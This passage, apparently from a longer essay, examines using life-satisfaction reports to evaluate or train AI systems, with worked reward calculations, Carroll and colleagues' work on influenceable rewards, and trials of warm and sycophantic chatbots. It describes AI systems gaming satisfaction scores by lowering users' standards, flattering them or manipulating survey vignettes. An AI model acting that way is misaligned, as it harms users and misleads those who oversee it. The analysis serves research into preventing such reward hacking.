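Evidence can also test several claims in the debate over Barnes's view. If disability lowers satisfaction mainly through ableism, the loss should be much smaller where buildings are accessible and employers are willing to hire disabled people. If the main cause is the difficulty of adjusting to a new disability, the loss should nearly disappear among people who have been disabled for a long time. A large loss among people long used to a stable disability, even in the most accessible places, would be strong evidence against the mere-difference view, at least for anyone who thinks satisfaction tracks welfare.

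Surveys can't show whether being able to walk is good for the teacher even if she doesn't miss it, or how broadly to word a list of capabilities. They also can't show whether satisfaction is enough to make life go well for the labourer who knows his options and has thought about them. Two people could agree on every fact about him, including how he feels from hour to hour, and still disagree about how well he is doing.

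They may not need to agree to decide what to do. If the labourer would accept more food, a better wage and a school place for his daughter, then his own choices and Nussbaum's list both favour offering them. The choice between theories matters in practice mainly when someone turns such an offer down.

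## Using satisfaction reports to score futures shaped by AI

Several researchers have proposed judging or training AI systems by people's well-being, but few have tested the idea. An AI system that talks to people every day might be able to change the standards they use to judge their lives, which employers and governments mostly cannot do. If developers rewarded the system for high satisfaction ratings, it could learn to lower people's standards instead of improving their lives.

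### Proposals to measure or maximise well-being

Some early proposals concerned recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts to show people. *Aligning Daily Activities with Personality* (2019) proposed one that suggests daily activities to make users happier and more satisfied with their lives. Its algorithm predicts users' well-being from how well their activities match their personalities. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes long-term well-being as a major open problem. Designers would have to define well-being for each setting, measure it among real users and optimise for results months or years away.

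More recent proposals are about chatbots, which companies train partly on people's choices between two answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this favours answers that please immediately. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" comforts the user each time, but over several weeks it may delay an honest look at the relationship.

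Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot and later, if the measures proved valid, to train it. For evaluation, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, along with measures of regret and progress towards the user's goals.

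Proponents answer the objection that satisfaction data would be noisy and intrusive by saying that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects users' lives and which nobody audits. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address ratings that rise because users have come to expect less, a problem that more data wouldn't fix.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and write well-being into the objective of an AI system:

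R = αΠ + βF

Π is a conventional target such as profit or engagement, F measures flourishing, and α and β are weights. F covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and self-rated life satisfaction is one of its indicators. Ruan and colleagues think β should approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. They say their measure isn't ready to serve as a reward function. They would approve a system only if no important dimension fell below an agreed threshold and no group suffered an unacceptable loss. Without such conditions, a system could make up for a loss in one dimension with a gain in another. If all six dimensions have equal weight, a gain of 3 points in emotional well-being outweighs a loss of 2 points in relationships.

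*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes a benchmark that scores chatbots' answers on seven dimensions, partly by whether an answer would plausibly increase lasting subjective well-being. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A chatbot with six scores of 90 and one of 10 would get 66 instead of 79. But the benchmark only scores the effects an answer might have on people, and doesn't use reports from the people themselves.

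Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want to make flourishing a technical target. But in *Positive Alignment* they warn against AI systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize". They worry about paternalism and want users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means, though this helps only if the system can't influence what they decide.

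### Two futures with the same score

We can use the rescaling formula from the Ukrainian case, LS = (h − k) / d, to see how a system might exploit a satisfaction score. Here k is the shift in the scale and d is the size of a step.

In future A, people's latent satisfaction is 8 and their scale hasn't moved. In future B, latent satisfaction is 6 and the scale has shifted down by two steps. The reports are:

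Future A: (8 − 0) / 1 = 8

Future B: (6 − (−2)) / 1 = 8

People in B are less satisfied, but the two futures would rank equally in a survey. The top of B's scale corresponds to a latent satisfaction of 8, so the average life in A is as good as the best life people in B can imagine.

Now suppose a population starts with a latent satisfaction of 6 and an unshifted scale. An AI system can improve people's lives by two steps, which takes five years, or lower their scale by two steps, which takes one year. If the system's reward is the sum of the yearly reports over ten years, it gets:

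Improving lives: 5 × 6 + 5 × 8 = 70

Lowering the scale: 1 × 6 + 9 × 8 = 78

Training would favour lowering the standard people use to rate their lives, because that raises the reports sooner than improving their lives does. The system wouldn't need to understand that it was deceiving anyone. If improving lives were faster, training would favour that instead, since the reward is the same either way.

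### Rewards that a system can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In the usual mathematical model of AI training, a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed rule determines the reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes any beliefs, preferences or emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. The system's actions can change θ, and θ determines the reward. In the example above, k is part of θ.

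If the system's reward at each step depends on how the person judges things at that step, it maximises

R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*, and illustrate it with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this changes Bob, so it gains 100 points for each one after that. By the third step it has gained more than it lost. They also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system planning far enough ahead will change the person whenever the changed person would give it a higher average reward in the long run. This holds even if making the change brings a one-off loss. For example, if the changed person gives half a point more every year, the system makes up a loss of 20 points in 40 years.

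Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper, had made its basic argument in 2019, which is that a system that tries to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In the paper's example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

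Future B is an easier case than Alice's, because its people would agree that A is better. Over the ten years, improving lives scores 70 on the original scale and leaving them unchanged scores 60. On the lowered scale, the totals are 90 and 80. Improving lives scores higher on either scale, as long as the same scale is used throughout. Lowering the scale earns the system more reward only because the reward adds up reports made on different scales. A fixed scale wouldn't settle Alice's case, because her earlier and later selves disagree about what is good for her. Whether she is now worse off depends on the theory of welfare, as it did for the contented labourer.

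Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences and make the later person miserable |
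| Natural shifts reward | That of the person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they would have changed | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, about the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows quick forms of influence |
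| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become, each of which must find the result no worse than inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

The last objective is the safest, but it could prevent a lot of good. Carroll and colleagues accept that some systems, such as therapy chatbots, are meant to change people. Suppose a chatbot could help a newly paralysed woman stop longing to walk. If she now regards giving up that wish as a betrayal of herself, the objective forbids this help, even if she would later be grateful for it.

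This analysis also complicates the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to judge chatbots over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues find that optimising over a longer period can discourage some bad influence. A website optimised for clicks will favour clickbait, but one optimised for visits over a year may not, because disappointed users stop coming back. However, a longer period also gives a system more time to influence users slowly and benefit from doing so. Judging chatbots by users' satisfaction after six months could therefore discourage flattery but reward chatbots that gradually lower users' expectations.

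### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Carroll and colleagues rely on invented examples and leave tests with human data to later work. Chatbot trials have begun to show how real users' ratings change over several weeks.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They set the degree of warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies typically use in training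 overestimate how much people will like such chatbots in the long run.

The narrowing looks like hedonic adaptation, but rescaling could also explain it. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell while ratings of the cold ones rose, as we would expect if people got used to whichever chatbot they had. But each participant knew only one chatbot and may have come to use it as the standard for "engaging", which could produce the same pattern.

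Attachment changed differently from enjoyment. Participants with warmer chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood by the chatbots over time. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health. A company that measured how much people wanted to continue could mistake this attachment for a benefit.

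Another trial suggests that chatbots can change the standard by which people judge their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily, rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people assigned to a neutral chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. When the researchers controlled for the gap, the effect on social satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

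People's satisfaction with their social lives may have dropped because the chatbot raised their expectations of other people, which would be a reference-point shift. Another possibility, which the paper mentions, is that people who discussed their quarrels with a flattering chatbot came away with a lower opinion of those involved. The drop was small, and the measure was exploratory. But when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. So people may choose a product that makes them slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

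Other trials found little effect on well-being. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of talking to a companion chatbot with three weeks of word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks.

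The longest of these studies lasted about a year, but it was not a randomised trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the people who didn't return, but this correction can't rule out that people whose friendships were already failing turned to chatbots more.

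Ruan and colleagues complain that few studies compare using a chatbot with not using one. For example, the 28-day trial summarised in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) assigned all 981 participants to some version of ChatGPT. It can show whether voice and text affect loneliness differently, but not whether people would have been less lonely without the chatbot. A comparison group also helps researchers interpret unchanged ratings. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app for American students, was designed to distinguish between raising well-being and preventing a decline. If students usually become less happy during term, an app that keeps their ratings level has helped them.

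The method that Kirk and colleagues used also shows why AI models' reports about their own welfare are hard to interpret. They adjusted a model so that it showed simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences, and they could vary the strength of the adjustment continuously. If researchers can strengthen a model's claims about its feelings by changing one number, its claim to be content may only reflect how its developers trained it. A person who has lowered her standards has some level of satisfaction, even if her answer misreports it, but nobody knows whether an AI model has any.

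### What carries over from the human evidence

Retrospective ratings would fail for people born into future B. The injured woman can remember her life before the accident, but someone born in B has never lived under another standard.

Surveys could partly get around this because generations overlap. If researchers asked everyone every five years about life five years earlier, they could link the answers into a series, as Prati and Senik did for the United States. But covering a century would take 20 links, and an error of 0.1 points in each memory correction would add up to 2 points, the whole difference between A and B. The method also assumes that everyone alive at a given time uses the same scale, which would be false if grandparents still judged life by the standards of A while their grandchildren had grown up with those of B.

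Studies of adaptation have found that many people with severe disabilities remain less satisfied for years, and that Germans who fall into poverty don't get used to it. But nobody was systematically trying to make these people content, so the findings don't rule out that people could learn to be satisfied with a bad life. A system that spoke to someone every day from childhood, and learned which comparisons and explanations made her feel better, might get her to adapt much more fully.

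We don't know whether an AI system could choose what people think about before a life-satisfaction survey, but their answers can change a lot even without one, as they did when Gallup asked about politics first. A system that could do this might therefore raise its score easily, without changing people's lives or their lasting standards.

People born with a disability are perhaps the closest existing comparison to children raised in a future shaped by AI. They report higher satisfaction than people who become disabled later, which suggests that the standards people form early in life matter. But many of them live well by anyone's standards, so the comparison doesn't show that children would be content with whatever conditions they were raised in.

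### Judging the long-term future

Some recent writers ask how much better the long-term future could be than one in which humanity merely survives. *Better Futures*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%. Its author thinks a future in which we survive would probably still be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. *Convergence and Compromise*, also from Forethought, revises that estimate to between 5% and 10%, and examines whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

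Satisfaction ratings would be bad at detecting how far lives fall short of what is possible. Suppose people rate their lives at 8 on a ladder from 0 to 10 whose top is the best life they can imagine. If they learned that lives ten times as good were possible and stretched the scale to match, they would rate the same lives at 0.8. A population that has never heard of anything better could be satisfied with a small fraction of what was possible.

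Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends aiming for a society that can steer itself towards an excellent future, rather than choosing a final state in advance. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. On this approach, B could be a worse place to start from than A even if its people felt just as satisfied, because people who can't imagine a better life have less reason to look for one.

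### Possible remedies

One remedy would be to ask people how they feel at random moments, as in the dialysis study, instead of how satisfied they are with life. If people in B enjoy their days less than people in A, mood ratings might show it. But people can recalibrate those ratings too, and a system could learn to cheer them up just before each rating. Maximising mood would also discourage some worthwhile activities. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who is in pain during training but proud of her personal best.

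Fixed vignettes work better because both populations rate the same described lives. Suppose people in A rate one of these lives at 5. People in B, whose standard for each score is two steps lower, would rate it at 7. Subtracting the extra two points from the 8 that people in B report for their own lives gives the correct figure of 6. Unlike retrospective ratings, this method works for people who remember only one way of life, provided they understand the description as people in A do.

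The correction becomes unreliable if the system's reward depends on it, because the system could then gain by making people think worse of the life in the vignette. If people in B rated that life at 3, the correction would add two points instead of subtracting them, and B would score 10. The surveyors would have to keep the vignettes secret and replace them often.

Objective indicators such as life expectancy, nutrition and time spent with friends don't depend on how people use a satisfaction scale. If people in future B were less satisfied because they were hungry or isolated, these indicators would show it. But they can miss forms of unhappiness that nobody thought to measure, and they can be ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues note that greater use of support services may mean that people are struggling or that help has become easier to get. An AI system could also raise these indicators without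 making people better off, for example by scheduling more time with friends they no longer enjoy seeing.

People who have experienced both conditions can still disagree about which is better, as former and current colostomy patients did, and it wasn't clear which group was right. With AI, the second condition may also change how people judge. If everyone lived in A and then moved to B, they might prefer B only because it had lowered their standards. A fairer test would assign some volunteers to live under B's system first and others under A's, then have them switch. If both groups preferred A, that would be good evidence that A was better. If each group preferred wherever it had lived last, the judgements would mainly reflect adaptation. Such a test is feasible for chatbots over several months, but hardly for whole societies.

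The simplest protection is to keep the satisfaction score out of the training target and use it only to check results. Training then doesn't directly reward the system for lowering people's standards. Anderson and colleagues would start this way but later train on validated measures, because they think training only for immediate approval will keep undermining attempts to make a chatbot serve users better. They have a point, since a company that leaves well-being out of training will still train for some other goal.

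Developers can also train for a score indirectly. If a company tests 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users report the most satisfaction, it may select a version that lowers expectations, even though no version was trained to do so. Chance would also inflate the chosen version's score. If all 20 were equally good and each score had a typical error of 0.1 points, the highest would be about 0.19 points too high on average. The company could reduce both problems by choosing a version on other grounds and having an independent body survey its users afterwards, with questions the company hadn't seen.
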